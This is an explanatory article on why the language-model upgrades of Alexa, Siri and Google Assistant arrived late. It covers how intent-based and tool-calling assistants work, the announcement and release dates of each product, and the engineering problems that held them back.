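# Why the generative upgrades of Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant kept slipping

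## How does a voice assistant work, and what was a language model meant to change?

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests aloud or acts on them, for example by starting a song or switching off a lamp. Apple introduced Siri in October 2011, Amazon launched Alexa with its Echo speaker in November 2014, and Google followed with Google Assistant. All three became very widely used. Amazon had sold more than half a billion Alexa devices by June 2024, according to *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article that draws on interviews with more than a dozen former employees. In the same month, Apple said Siri handled 1.5 billion voice requests a day.

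In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, and people could hold a conversation with a computer in a way that Alexa and Siri had never allowed. Between 2023 and 2026 Amazon, Apple and Google each promised to rebuild their assistant around such a model, and each delivered later, or with less, than it had first announced. Amazon now sells its rebuilt assistant as Alexa+, and Apple's, called Siri AI, has been in public beta since September 2026. The delays are hard to understand without some idea of how the older assistants worked and what a language model does differently.

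### The older design

Alexa is a good example because Amazon invited outside programmers to extend it and so had to explain to them how it works. Siri has similar technical origins, as Goldman notes. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, described the steps Alexa follows in Amazon's *How our scientists are making Alexa smarter*.

An Echo speaker constantly runs a model on the device to detect the wake word. The default is "Alexa", and Amazon's *Key Terms to Know Before You Start Building Alexa Skills* lists "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer" as the other choices. Once the model detects the word, Amazon's servers process the audio that follows.

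The servers then have to work out when the speaker has finished, which engineers call endpointing. Half a second of silence may mean that the request is over, or that the user has paused mid-sentence to remember the name of a band. Waiting longer delays every reply, but waiting less cuts more people off. Raju, Khare and colleagues (2024), in *Two-pass Endpoint Detection for Speech Recognition*, measured a system of this kind at Amazon on recorded requests to voice assistants. Half the time it closed the request within 300 milliseconds of the last word, but in the slowest one per cent of cases it took 1.1 seconds or more. They then added another model, which checked each proposed stopping point against the sound and the words so far. Premature cut-offs fell by about 16% and the median delay did not change, though the delay in the slowest cases rose to about 1.3 seconds. In the user study behind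 *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022), almost all the participants brought up cut-offs, and one asked for a remedy for being cut off "mid sentence when I had a gap in speech".

Speech recognition turns the audio into text, and the next stage turns the text into an intent, a fixed category of request with blanks that Amazon calls slots. Amazon's *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* gives the example of an intent called PlanMyTrip. The programmer types in sentences a user might say ("i want to travel from seattle to portland next friday") and marks the parts that vary (the departure city, the destination and the date). When a user says something in a similar form, the software matches it to PlanMyTrip and fills in the slots.

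*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), a paper by the Amazon engineers who built this system, compares an intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to its parameters. It describes two parts to the matching. In the first, the software compiles the programmer's sample sentences into a grammar and checks whether the user's sentence fits. This part is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The second part is statistical and helps with wordings that the samples do not contain.

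The output is a small structured message, which goes to ordinary code that somebody wrote in advance for that intent. A "skill" is a bundle of intents and the code behind them, and outside developers had built more than 25,000 skills by November 2017. An intent's code looks something up or switches something on and returns a line of text. Speech synthesis reads the line aloud, which ends the exchange.

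Nothing in this chain composes a sentence or works out a plan. The models are small by today's standards and each request goes through the same few stages, so the reply can come quickly. The process is also repeatable, because two requests matched to the same intent with the same values in the blanks run the same code. Kumar and colleagues say their toolkit emphasises predictability, among other things. If the system assigns a sentence to the wrong intent today, it will probably do the same tomorrow, so an engineer can find the fault and fix it.

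### Where the older design stops

The weakness is that developers have to foresee each request. *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (Jeffress, 2018) explains to Alexa developers that an unforeseen request either matches no intent or is mapped to one that does not fit, which gives the user an irrelevant reply. Amazon's remedy was a catch-all intent, which did not fulfil the request but let a skill say that it could not help and suggest things it could do.

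A former intern on the Alexa team gave Goldman the example "I can't see, turn it all on." A person would understand this as a request to turn on the lights, but it mentions neither lights nor a lamp, and a programmer listing ways to ask for light would be unlikely to think of it. Amazon could add it to the list, but there would always be more phrases to add. Amazon also provided a search query slot that accepted almost any words, but its *Slot Type Reference* allows only one of these per intent and requires some fixed words around it, such as "search for". In practice, users did much of the adapting by learning which phrases worked, and, in the words of another former Amazon scientist, ended up "talking in Alexa language".

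The older design also had trouble with requests that involved more than one skill. Once a user opened a skill, they could not use Alexa's own functions until it closed. Amazon had a sound reason to isolate skills this way, since it did not want outside developers' code to spoil features that already worked. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the isolation made the interaction less natural. It also left no obvious way to handle a request that needs information from one skill and an action from another.

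### What a language model does instead

A large language model takes in text and calculates how likely each token it knows (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model learns to calculate these probabilities by training on an enormous amount of writing. Developers don't have to give it sample sentences for each kind of request, so "I can't see, turn it all on" is as usable an input as "turn on the lights".

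In most products the software picks the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the most likely token tends to produce dull text. As a result, the same question asked twice will get differently worded answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, commercial services can still give different answers to identical requests, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

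The output varies mainly because, to save money, a service processes many users' requests together in batches whose size keeps changing. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the output may then differ too. Hardware and number formats also matter, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measures when and how far outputs diverge.

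Engineers can remove this variation, and LMSYS describes serving software that does so. This restores only part of the old predictability. A model that gives identical output for identical text may still treat "turn it all on" and "turn everything on" differently, and its programmers have no list of intents that shows what it will do.

Some variety in wording is harmless and even pleasant in a chatbot, but an assistant has to act, and a language model on its own only produces text. Developers therefore use tool calls. They give the model a list of tools as part of its input, with each tool's name, a short description and the parameters it needs. When a request calls for a tool, the model writes a structured command instead of a sentence. A separate program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another command or replies to the user.

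The command a language model writes looks a lot like an intent with its blanks filled in, and it can run the same code. The attraction was that engineers would no longer have to foresee the user's sentence, as they did in the older design, but only the action, and the model could string several actions together in an order nobody had written down. But the model writes the command and the reply separately, so it can write "your timer is set" without having written the command that sets it. This is a form of hallucination, the usual term for a fluent but false statement by a model.

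In the first months after ChatGPT came out, the idea that a language model could switch on the lights in response to a loose remark "was not proven yet", the former intern told Goldman. As late as June 2024, a former Alexa manager thought that even the best models struggled to turn speech into a working command. Models have since become much better at this, but Amazon had already shown its new Alexa on stage in September 2023.

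### Two requests through both designs

In the older design, a request such as "set a timer for ten minutes" begins when the assistant detects its wake word. The servers decide when the speaker has finished, and speech recognition turns the audio into text. The system matches the text to a timer intent with one blank to fill, the duration. In the format that Amazon documents for outside developers, "ten minutes" becomes PT10M, a standard code for a length of time, and Alexa's built-in timer probably works similarly. A few lines of code then start a countdown, and a voice confirms it.

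An assistant built on a language model starts in much the same way. The model then receives the text along with a list of its tools, and writes a call to the timer tool with a duration of ten minutes. The timer software starts the countdown and reports back, and the model writes a confirmation. This helps users who say something like "the pasta box says ten minutes, give me a shout", but not those who use the standard phrase. The system also has to run a much larger model for a trivial job, and it can make new mistakes, such as setting an alarm for ten o'clock.

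The other request comes from Apple's developer conference in June 2024. An Apple presenter, Kelsey Peterson, imagined picking up her mother from the airport and asked, "Siri, when is my mom's flight landing?" In Apple's *Keynote (ASL)*, a transcript of the event, she explains that Siri checks flight details from her mother's email against live flight tracking. She then asked about their lunch plan, which her mother had mentioned in a text message, and how long the drive from the airport would take. Apple (2024) repeated the flight question in its press release. According to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence*, the group of features it belongs to had generated the most excitement at the demonstration.

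An assistant of the older type could deal with a near relative of this question. A programmer can write a flight-status intent with a blank for the flight number, and "is United 482 on time?" would go through it without trouble. "My mom's flight" contains no flight number. The number is in an email, and the flight-status code has no access to the email and no reason to look there. The blogger John Gruber went through the difficulties in March 2025, in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*. If one adds the smaller steps that he passes over, an assistant that has heard the question correctly must still do all of the following:

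1. Work out who "my mom" is, from the user's contacts. Siri could already do this.
2. Search the user's mail and messages for anything about a flight of hers. Apple's plan was to use what it calls a semantic index, a catalogue on the phone of information from across the user's apps.
3. Pick the right message. Gruber's point is that the user obviously means the current trip, and not the one from 2019 or last December.
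4. Extract the airline, flight number and date, and, if she is changing planes, choose the flight that lands where the user will be waiting.
5. Send those details to a live flight-tracking service.
6. Take the latest estimated arrival from the result, as opposed to the time on the ticket, and give it in the right time zone.

Only a language model is flexible enough to make it conceivable to handle this for any user, any mother and any airline's style of email. But the six steps form a chain, so an error at any one of them spoils the answer, and Peterson's follow-up questions add more steps. To give the drive time, Siri has to find the right text message, identify the restaurant from it and then call a maps service. Apple also needed app developers to declare what Siri may find and do inside their apps, through a system called App Intents. Two years later, personal context and action across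 apps were still central to what Apple (2026) promised when it unveiled Siri AI.

### Reading an answer and trusting one

If a chatbot gets the flight wrong, its user can reread the answer on the screen, doubt it and ask again before anything has happened. A voice assistant's user is often in the kitchen or the car and hears a single sentence, which would sound equally confident whether it came from this week's email or one from five years ago. To check it, they would have to open their mail, find the message and look up the flight, which is the work they had hoped to avoid.

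Prasad similarly contrasted Alexa with search engines, which return "10 blue links" and let the user choose. Alexa was supposed to choose an interpretation itself and act on it. Gruber described what a wrong answer would mean for the flight. If Siri says 4:30 and the plane lands at 7:30, the user has an annoying wait. If it landed at 1:30, the user's mother has been standing at the airport for three hours. A timer that never started matters less, but the user still finds out too late.

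A chatbot's user can catch an error before acting on it, while an assistant's user will often have only the reply to go on. The difference is not sharp, because an assistant on a phone can display the email it relied on, and plenty of people take a chatbot at its word.

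## What was promised, and when did it arrive?

Each company announced its rebuilt assistant, let some people try it, and let in more people later, in some cases holding features back the whole time. "Late" can therefore mean several things, so the table below separates four dates: the announcement, the earliest date by which the company aimed to have the assistant in users' hands, the date when ordinary customers first got it, and the general release, when anyone with a suitable device could use it without an invitation. Google has two rows because it replaced Google Assistant on phones and on home speakers separately.

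| Assistant | Announced | First target | First users | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ (United States) | 20 September 2023 | Free preview by the end of 2023 | End of March 2025 | 4 February 2026 |
| Personalised Siri, delivered as part of Siri AI | 10 June 2024 | Spring 2025 | 14 September 2026, as a public beta | None by early December 2026 |
| Gemini on Android phones | October 2023, as Assistant with Bard | Within months | February 2024 | February 2024 as an option; the only Google assistant on most phones from September 2026 |
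| Gemini for Home | March 2025 | Early access from October 2025 | October 2025 | Still in early access in July 2026 |

Some of the first targets are firmer than others. An Amazon executive announced that company's target publicly, while Apple's public wording was less specific than its plan. Companies seldom publish internal deadlines, so several dates below come from leaked documents or reporters' unnamed sources.

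### Amazon

Amazon showed its new Alexa at an event on 20 September 2023 and covered it in a live blog (Amazon, 2023). It wrote that a new language model would connect to hundreds of thousands of devices and services. A customer could use one sentence to set up a nightly routine that announced the children's bedtime, dimmed the upstairs lights and turned on a bedroom fan. On an Echo with a screen, customers who enrolled could start talking by facing the device, without the wake word. In the same post, Amazon called getting a language model to use other software reliably "one of the unsolved challenges with LLMs", then said the new Alexa would do it.

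The post was vaguer about dates. American customers would get a free preview "soon", and Alexa would have a more expressive voice early in 2024. In an interview published the next day as Rev's *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript* (2023), Dave Limp, who then ran Amazon's devices business, said that by the end of the year Amazon would offer the free preview to anybody with an Echo.

That did not happen. According to Day and Gurman (2025), in *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa voice assistant*, Amazon was aiming internally for a test version in early 2024, and executives were confident enough to invite customers to register their interest. The launch then slipped by about a year because the software was not ready. Oddly, the internal target was later than the date Limp gave in public. The target may have already moved in the weeks after the event, or Limp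 may have been optimistic.

Amazon tested an early version with some users under the name "Let's Chat" and later cut off access to it, according to Engadget's *Amazon reportedly bumped back its AI-powered Alexa to next year* (2024). The first users in the table do not include these testers, because Amazon withdrew that version and continued to rework it.

Amazon missed several dates for the new Alexa in 2024. In August, Reuters reported (via TechCentral) that Amazon would release it in October and probably charge $5 to $10 a month, while the older Alexa would remain free. In *Leaked Amazon documents identify critical flaws in the delayed AI reboot*, Del Rey (2024) identified at least three target dates for that year from internal papers, the last of them 14 November. These were dates for announcing the new Alexa, which Amazon had already announced in September 2023. In November, testers'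 scores were still below Amazon's target, and Amazon moved the launch into 2025.

Amazon unveiled the assistant a second time in New York on 26 February 2025, under the name Alexa+. It had expected to release the assistant at the event, but after more wrong answers in testing it postponed the release to the end of March at the earliest, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Mobile World Live. Amazon met that date. On 31 March, Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025) reported that a small number of users had access, without several of the features from the February event.

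Amazon then added users by invitation for ten months, a period it called Early Access, and tens of millions of people joined. It did not open the browser version, Alexa.com, to everyone in Early Access until about nine months after the first users got in. Amazon opened Alexa+ to all its American customers on 4 February 2026 (TechRepublic, *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*, 2026). The service costs $19.99 a month, or nothing for members of Prime, Amazon's delivery and video subscription. People without Prime can also use a limited text version for free (Amazon, 2026).

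Amazon is repeating the same process later in other countries, and Amazon (2026) gives a date for each. Canada came first, with Early Access from 20 November 2025 and full release on 11 June 2026, a little under seven months later. Early Access began in Mexico on 22 January 2026, the UK on 19 March, Italy on 15 April, Spain on 23 April, Germany and Austria on 7 May, France on 26 May, Brazil on 18 June, Australia on 6 August, India on 16 September and Japan on 29 October. All eleven were still in Early Access at the end of October 2026. Mexico had been in it for more than nine months, longer than Canada was. Amazon plans to add more than ten further countries in 2027.

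It would be unfair to count the later launches abroad as slips. Amazon's 2023 post offered the preview only to customers in the United States, and Amazon does not seem to have missed any dates it set for other countries. Still, British customers who saw the 2023 demonstration waited two and a half years for an invitation.

### Apple

Apple announced the personalised Siri at its developer conference on 10 June 2024. It said Siri would be able to use information from the owner's messages, mail and other apps, take account of what was on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps. Apple said publicly that some features of Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, would arrive over the following year. Its own plan was to release the personalised Siri in spring 2025.

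Apple released other parts of the package in the meantime. By March 2025 iPhone owners could type requests to Siri, ask it for help with Apple products and have it pass questions to ChatGPT. Siri had also become somewhat better at following a conversation. These parts were easier because none required Siri to find the right email or operate another company's app.

At the end of February 2025, the rest of Apple's Siri upgrade still seemed to be on its way. Axios' *Amazon debuts Alexa+, its next-generation AI assistant* (2025), written on the day of Amazon's event, described Apple as "due to release an update to Siri". Nine days later, on 7 March, Apple told John Gruber that the personalised features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year", without naming a month.

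Apple's new internal target was March 2026, when it planned to release the features in iOS 26.4, an update to the iPhone's operating system issued between the major yearly versions. In February 2026, Apple postponed them again.

Apple unveiled Siri AI on 8 June 2026, almost exactly two years after the original announcement. It was a rebuilt Siri that included the personal context and actions across apps promised in 2024, along with other features. A public beta followed on 14 September with iOS 27. It works only in English and on recent iPhones, with further restrictions in the European Union and China. As of early December 2026, Siri AI is still in beta.

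Apple's delay is a little awkward to measure because the product changed. Part of the wait was for the 2024 features, and part was presumably for the rest of the rebuild. But Apple did not release the personalised features separately at an earlier date, so iPhone owners who wanted them had to wait until 14 September 2026.

### Google on phones

In October 2023, two weeks after Amazon, Google announced Assistant with Bard, which was to combine Google Assistant with Bard, its chatbot at the time. Google planned to release it to testers first, then to the public on Android phones and iPhones over the next few months.

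No product of that name ever reached the public. In February 2024 Google renamed Bard as Gemini and released a Gemini app for Android. Anyone who installed it could choose to have Gemini answer instead of Google Assistant when they held down the power button or said "Hey Google". Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* describes an assistant "built from the ground up", a different plan from adding a chatbot to the existing one. Google kept roughly to its schedule, about four months from announcement to public release, by leaving the old assistant in place and releasing a new one alongside it.

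Google's delays were in retiring the classic Google Assistant. It set the first date for this in March 2025, when Marquardt (2025) wrote in *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* that the classic Assistant would no longer be accessible on most phones, or available to download, later that year. He also wrote that millions of people had already switched, and that phones too old to run Gemini would keep the classic Assistant.

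On 20 December 2025, a community manager on the Gemini team announced in a Google forum that the work of upgrading Google Assistant users would continue into 2026 to "make sure we deliver a seamless transition" (PPC Land, 2025). On its help page for Android Auto, the system that puts a phone's apps on a car's screen, Google wrote that Google Assistant would be available "until March 2026". heise online's *Google Assistant* reported March as the end date for smartphones generally. Google later removed the month from the help page and promised only to upgrade users "in 2026".

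On 4 August 2026 Google emailed users the final date. It would begin removing Google Assistant from phones and tablets on 4 September, and the process might take a few weeks (Li, 2026, *Google Assistant shutting down on Android and Wear OS in September*). The removal also covered devices that work through a phone, such as watches, headphones and Android Auto. According to the email, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026), Google Assistant would continue in cars with Google's software built in.

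Google met its date this time. By 28 September, Gemini was widely replacing Assistant on phones, according to *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026). The next day, Simons (2026) checked three phones and found that none still had the option to switch back, as reported in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*.

On phones, Google's move to a language model was mostly a long changeover rather than a delay. It took about two years and seven months from the first optional release to the removal of the old assistant. From early on, people with a suitable phone could choose the language model or stay with Google Assistant. By January 2026, heise online judged, the switch was largely complete on phones from makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi, as well as on televisions and watches. Alexa and Siri users had no equivalent to switch to in 2024.

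The last step, however, was delayed about nine months past Google's own date, probably for a reason similar to what held up Amazon and Apple. When Marquardt set the first retirement date, he listed recent improvements to the Gemini app, including playing music, setting timers and acting from a locked screen, all of which Google Assistant had done for years. A company can offer a new assistant that is weak at timers as long as the old one is easy to switch back to, but it can't easily remove the old one until the new one has caught up. Google did not give this as its reason, and "a seamless transition" could also cover other problems, such as languages or old devices.

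### Google in the home

Speakers and displays followed a later schedule. In the same March 2025 post, Marquardt said that a new Gemini-based experience was coming to home devices, and that Google Assistant would continue on them until then. In August 2025 Google named the product Gemini for Home and said that early access would start in October. Early access started on schedule, and that same month Google began offering Gemini Live, a mode for open-ended conversation, on its speakers.

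As with Alexa+, the rollout was gradual. Gemini Live went first to models such as the Nest Mini, the Nest Audio and the Nest Hub Max. It reached the first-generation Google Home Mini and Nest Hub only in July 2026, according to McNeal (2026) in *Google expands Gemini Live to some of its oldest smart speakers*, and their owners needed a paid subscription to Google Home Premium. Nine months into the rollout of Gemini for Home, they also still had to sign up for early access, according to TechRadar's *Google is expanding Gemini Live to first-gen smart speakers and displays*.

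Google's August 2026 email announced the end of Google Assistant only on phones and the devices paired with them, and gave no date for home devices. *Cette fois, c'est fini* (Rakt, 2026) noted that the old assistant was still working on Google Home and Nest devices at the end of September. On 25 November, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) described the move from Google Assistant as still under way but going better than before. Google had just finished rolling out faster responses to common smart home commands, and the same update fixed problems with follow-up requests and stopping music.

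Google met its stated target for Gemini for Home, which was to begin early access in October 2025. But it set that target late, and its speakers began to get Gemini about twenty months after its phones did and about three years after ChatGPT appeared.

### Measuring the slip

The number of months depends a good deal on which promise one starts from. The next table counts from each of the main ones.

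| Product and promise | Target | Actual date | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Alexa, preview promised by Limp | End of 2023 | End of March 2025 | 15 |
| New Alexa, internal target for a test version | Early 2024 | End of March 2025 | 12 to 15 |
| New Alexa, release reported in August 2024 | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | 5 to 6 |
| Personalised Siri, original plan | Spring 2025 | 14 September 2026 | 15 to 18 |
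| Personalised Siri, internal target after the first delay | March 2026 | 14 September 2026 | About 6 |
| Removal of Google Assistant from phones | End of 2025 | September 2026 | About 9 |
| Gemini for Home, early access | October 2025 | October 2025 | 0 |

Amazon and Apple were both roughly fifteen months late, or a little more, counting from the first target to the first customers. Counting from a revised target would make any company's delay look shorter. The fifteen-month figure slightly understates Amazon's delay, because Limp promised that at the end of 2023 anyone with an Echo would get a preview, but the March 2025 release went to only a small number of people. Americans in general could not use Alexa+ until February 2026, 25 months after the end of 2023.

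Delay can also be measured from the announcement to the day customers first got the upgrade, ignoring the targets. By that count, Amazon took 18 months and Apple 27, while Google took four on phones and seven in the home. This measure is also flawed, because it favours companies that announce late. Apple could have cut its figure to three months by not announcing the personalised Siri until June 2026. But Amazon and Apple chose when to announce, and customers bought devices before the upgrades arrived.

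The three companies' releases also differed in whether they were late, incomplete or both. Amazon's was both, with some promised features still missing when the first customers got access. Apple released what it had roughly on time but held back the personalised features until it had rebuilt Siri around them, so customers had a partial product for a year and a half before the delayed features arrived. On phones, Google released its new assistant promptly but without some basic features, and for more than two years users could switch back to the old one.

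## Why was it so hard to add a language model to an assistant that already worked?

When ChatGPT came out, Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant could already set timers and switch on lights, and language models could make sense of phrases the assistants weren't built to handle. But in January 2025, after two years of trying to combine the two, Amazon said it could not simply lay a language model over the existing Alexa service, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon races to transplant Alexa’s ‘brain’ with generative AI* (2025), a republished Financial Times article.

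Engineers can add a language model to an assistant in two basic ways. In a bolt-on design, they keep the old assistant's code and put the model beside it. An orchestrator, software that routes each part of a request to a model, data source or tool, sends "set a timer for ten minutes" to the old code and "why do eggs go hard when you boil them?" to the language model. The timer code doesn't need rewriting, so timers work as well as before, and the company can release something quickly. But some requests need both systems. "Set a timer for a soft-boiled egg" requires the model's general knowledge and the old code's timer. If the user then says "make it a minute longer", whichever system handles that request needs a record of what the other just did.

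In a rebuild, a language model receives nearly every request, and the old functions become its tools. The egg timer is easy because the same model has the knowledge, the tool and the conversation so far. But engineers have to turn every old function into a tool and check that the model uses it correctly, including rarely used functions that some people rely on. The model may also fail at requests that the old code handled perfectly. Customers either wait for this work to be finished or use an assistant that has lost some of its abilities.

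### Google's bolt-on for phones

The Gemini app that Google released for Android in February 2024 relied on Google Assistant to carry out certain requests. These covered alarms and timers, phone calls and messages, phone settings such as the flashlight, smart home devices, and announcements to other devices in the house, according to 9to5Google's *What Google Assistant features Gemini can and cannot access* (2024).

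This design let Google release Gemini quickly, but anything Google had not arranged to pass across didn't work. Gemini could not set reminders, act as an interpreter or play podcasts, radio stations or music from other companies' services. It also could not start a routine, a set of actions the user has grouped under one command. Google told users to switch back to the old assistant for reminders. A reader commented that Gemini could not create calendar events either, and Google added that feature soon afterwards.

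Some people who switched also lost functions that did not involve speaking. Routines attached to an alarm in the phone's Clock app stopped running, probably because the app relied on Google Assistant to run them. Assistant was built into many other products. It ran the microphone button in Google Maps, voice typing on Google's keyboard, and Android Auto, and Google left it there when it launched Gemini. Within days of the launch, 9to5Google (2024) reported a general feeling among users that Gemini was not ready to take over. Another 9to5Google article from early 2024 predicted a very long transition, in which Google would have to replicate Assistant "painstakingly" on each type of device. Google indeed did not begin removing Assistant from phones until September 2026.

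Google filled the gaps one at a time. In its later comparison of the two assistants, Google described shopping lists, calendar events, playlists, messages and routines as available in Gemini or coming soon. At that stage users could start a routine by voice, but not yet by typing. Google also removed functions from the old assistant, including interpreter mode, scheduled family announcements, and alarms that play music or radio, which left fewer for Gemini to match.

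### Siri in two halves

Apple also began with a bolt-on, but customers never received it. *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, a Bloomberg report (Gurman and Bennett, 2025), describes how Apple essentially split Siri's infrastructure in half. The old code handled existing features such as setting alarms, and new code handled requests that drew on the user's personal data. Apple considered this arrangement clumsy but necessary to release the new features as soon as possible, yet it caused delays. Employees said that individual features might look good, but that things began to break when engineers merged the code to test the pieces together.

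One likely reason the two halves of Siri fail together, even though each works alone, is that a team testing the personal-data half can give it only requests that belong there. In the merged Siri, other software must first decide which half gets each request, and the old half already responds to many of the same words. "Remind me to leave when my mom's flight lands" includes a reminder, which the old Siri had handled for years, but it also requires searching the user's email, which only the new code could do. Sending it to either half alone would give a bad result.

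Apple found out late how serious the problem was. It planned to release the upgrade in April 2025 with the iPhone update iOS 18.4. A few weeks beforehand, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, began running a test version on his own phone. According to executives who spoke to Gurman and Bennett, he was shocked to find that many of the promised features did not work, including a voice search for the user's driver's licence number. When Apple showed these features to the public the previous June, it used videos of early prototypes, according to iClarified's *Why Apple Still Can't Catch Up in AI* (2025), which summarises the same report.

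### Two accounts of the version Apple dropped

In a June 2025 interview published in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence, according to Apple* (Ulanoff, 2025), Apple executive Craig Federighi said that Apple had planned two versions of Siri's architecture. Version one was running shortly before the June 2024 conference, and Apple was highly confident it could deliver it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers spent months making it work with more apps and improving its search, but the limits of the design kept it below the quality customers expected. In spring 2025 Apple decided to switch to version two, which Federighi called "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

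Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, explained the delay after Apple unveiled Siri AI in June 2026. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, he said that Apple had built a first version the year before that was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri" and added tool calling. It worked, he said, but the team did not think it delivered the vision and experience they wanted. Apple therefore chose its other design, which required much more extensive changes, and rebuilt Siri from the ground up. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026), whose reporter attended the same talk, gives the same account.

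The two men agree on the main point. Apple built something on top of the old Siri, got it running, judged it not good enough and replaced it with a more thorough design. This also fits Gurman and Bennett's report that Siri had two halves.

Federighi and Rockwell seem to disagree about how much of the earlier work survived. Federighi told Ulanoff that version two was not a fresh start and that version one was "sort of half" of it, while Rockwell said that Apple tore Siri to the ground. They may have been talking about different parts of Siri, though this is a guess. Federighi described extending the new architecture across the whole of Siri, which would mean keeping the new code and replacing the old code that still handled tasks such as alarms. Rockwell could have been referring to the replacement of the original Siri.

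Federighi and Rockwell also gave different reasons for the delay. Federighi said the software's quality was too low, whereas Rockwell said it was not ambitious enough, which is a more flattering reason to be late. Federighi's reported shock at how little worked on his test phone supports his account. In June 2025 he said that version two was also already working inside Apple, but that its quality was not yet high enough to set a release date. Both men seem to have used "working" for software that ran, whether or not it was reliable enough to sell.

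Federighi and Rockwell may not have been describing the same first version. Federighi's dates from 2024, and Rockwell said only that Apple had built his "last year". He may have meant the software he inherited when he took over, or a later attempt that Apple intended for its missed target of March 2026. Gurman reported that in August 2025, between the two interviews, Federighi told employees the "end-to-end revamp" had given Apple the results it needed and would allow a bigger upgrade than the one it had announced. But Apple postponed the release again six months later, and neither executive's account covers that postponement.

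Press reports in 2025 also used the code name Linwood for a version of the new Siri that ran on Apple's own models. Neither Federighi nor Rockwell used the name in these accounts, so it is unclear whether Linwood was the first version, the second or something in between. It may not correspond to a single version number, because Federighi's numbers describe how the parts of Siri fit together, while the code name seems to have referred to whose language model Siri used. Apple could have changed one without the other.

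### How Siri AI fits together

The design Apple eventually released has one orchestrator for all of Siri, called the system orchestrator. It uses language models, some on the device and some on Apple's servers, and two components that stay entirely on the device. One is the index behind Apple's search feature, Spotlight. Siri uses this index to find things in the user's messages, emails and photos, which seems to be the job Apple gave to a "semantic index" in 2024. The other is the App Toolbox, presumably the collection of actions that apps have made available.

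In one of Apple's examples, a user receives a text about a potluck dinner and asks Siri what to bring. Siri takes the content of the screen as part of the request, and a model suggests some dishes. The user picks one and asks Siri to add the recipe to the Notes app. This requires an action in Notes that creates or edits a note, and Siri has to fill in the text.

Siri can carry out that last step because somebody at Apple wrote an action for Notes in advance. App Intents, the system for declaring such actions, relies on prewritten actions, as older voice assistants did. A developer briefly describes the action, lists the information it needs, and supplies the code that carries it out. The language model then chooses the action that fits a request.

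If nobody has declared an action, Siri AI can't perform it. *The New Siri AI*, a blogger's review written during the summer 2026 test period, found that Siri chose and used the available actions quite reliably but could do nothing else, even in Apple's own apps and the iPhone's settings. Siri could see a snapshot of the screen but could not tap or scroll, so when an action was missing it often told the user which steps to take by hand. The reviewer found this lacklustre next to agents such as Claude and Codex on the Mac, which will move the mouse themselves until the job is done. Still, he was using his calendar and reminders more than ever because Siri had made it so much easier to add things to them.

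Finding information depends on developers too. Apple says Siri can use personal context from other companies' apps only if their developers integrate them with Spotlight. If a user's mother sends her flight details through a messaging app that isn't integrated, Siri can't look them up, however good its language model is.

Rebuilding Siri could not solve this problem, because other companies have to do much of the work, and they had little reason to hurry. Developers who declared actions for the personalised Siri in 2024 had to wait two years for a Siri that could use them as Apple had shown, although Apple's Shortcuts app could use them in the meantime. Apple could not offer developers many users until it released the new Siri. Restricting Siri to declared actions does have the advantage that each action runs code its developer wrote and tested, so Siri doesn't have to work out how to operate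 the app through its screen.

### What Amazon had to carry over

Amazon had the most to preserve, since it had sold half a billion devices and Alexa handled billions of requests a week. Several former employees told the Financial Times that the upgrade took so long largely because it was unexpectedly hard to switch from Alexa's simpler, predefined algorithms to language models and to combine the two.

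Part of Alexa's older technology came from Evi, a British start-up, and dated from 2012. The Irish Times describes it as a question-answering machine that searched a defined set of facts for the right response, such as the day's weather or a song in the user's library. That description fits Alexa's answers better than its skills, which worked by matching sentences to intents. Two former employees said the technology was hard to change quickly and had a clunky, disorganised code base. Mihail Eric, a former machine learning scientist on Alexa, complained that documentation was "either non-existent or stale". He was criticising the company generally, but poor documentation is a particular problem when the task is to reproduce what old software does.

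A big obstacle was the software that had to translate between the old systems and the new models. The old parts of Alexa exchanged small structured messages, while a language model works in text. To switch on "the lamp by the sofa", this software has to turn the phrase into that lamp's identifier and send it in the format the lamp's service requires. If the lamp is unplugged, the service returns an error, which the software has to translate into a form the model can use.

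Much earlier, Amazon had presented this problem as nearly solved. When it first showed a language model in Alexa, Rohit Prasad told VentureBeat that the model was already integrated with "thousands and thousands" of devices and services. Those connections probably existed, but a model with access to a service can still call it with the wrong details, or call the wrong service, and most of the work is checking that it doesn't.

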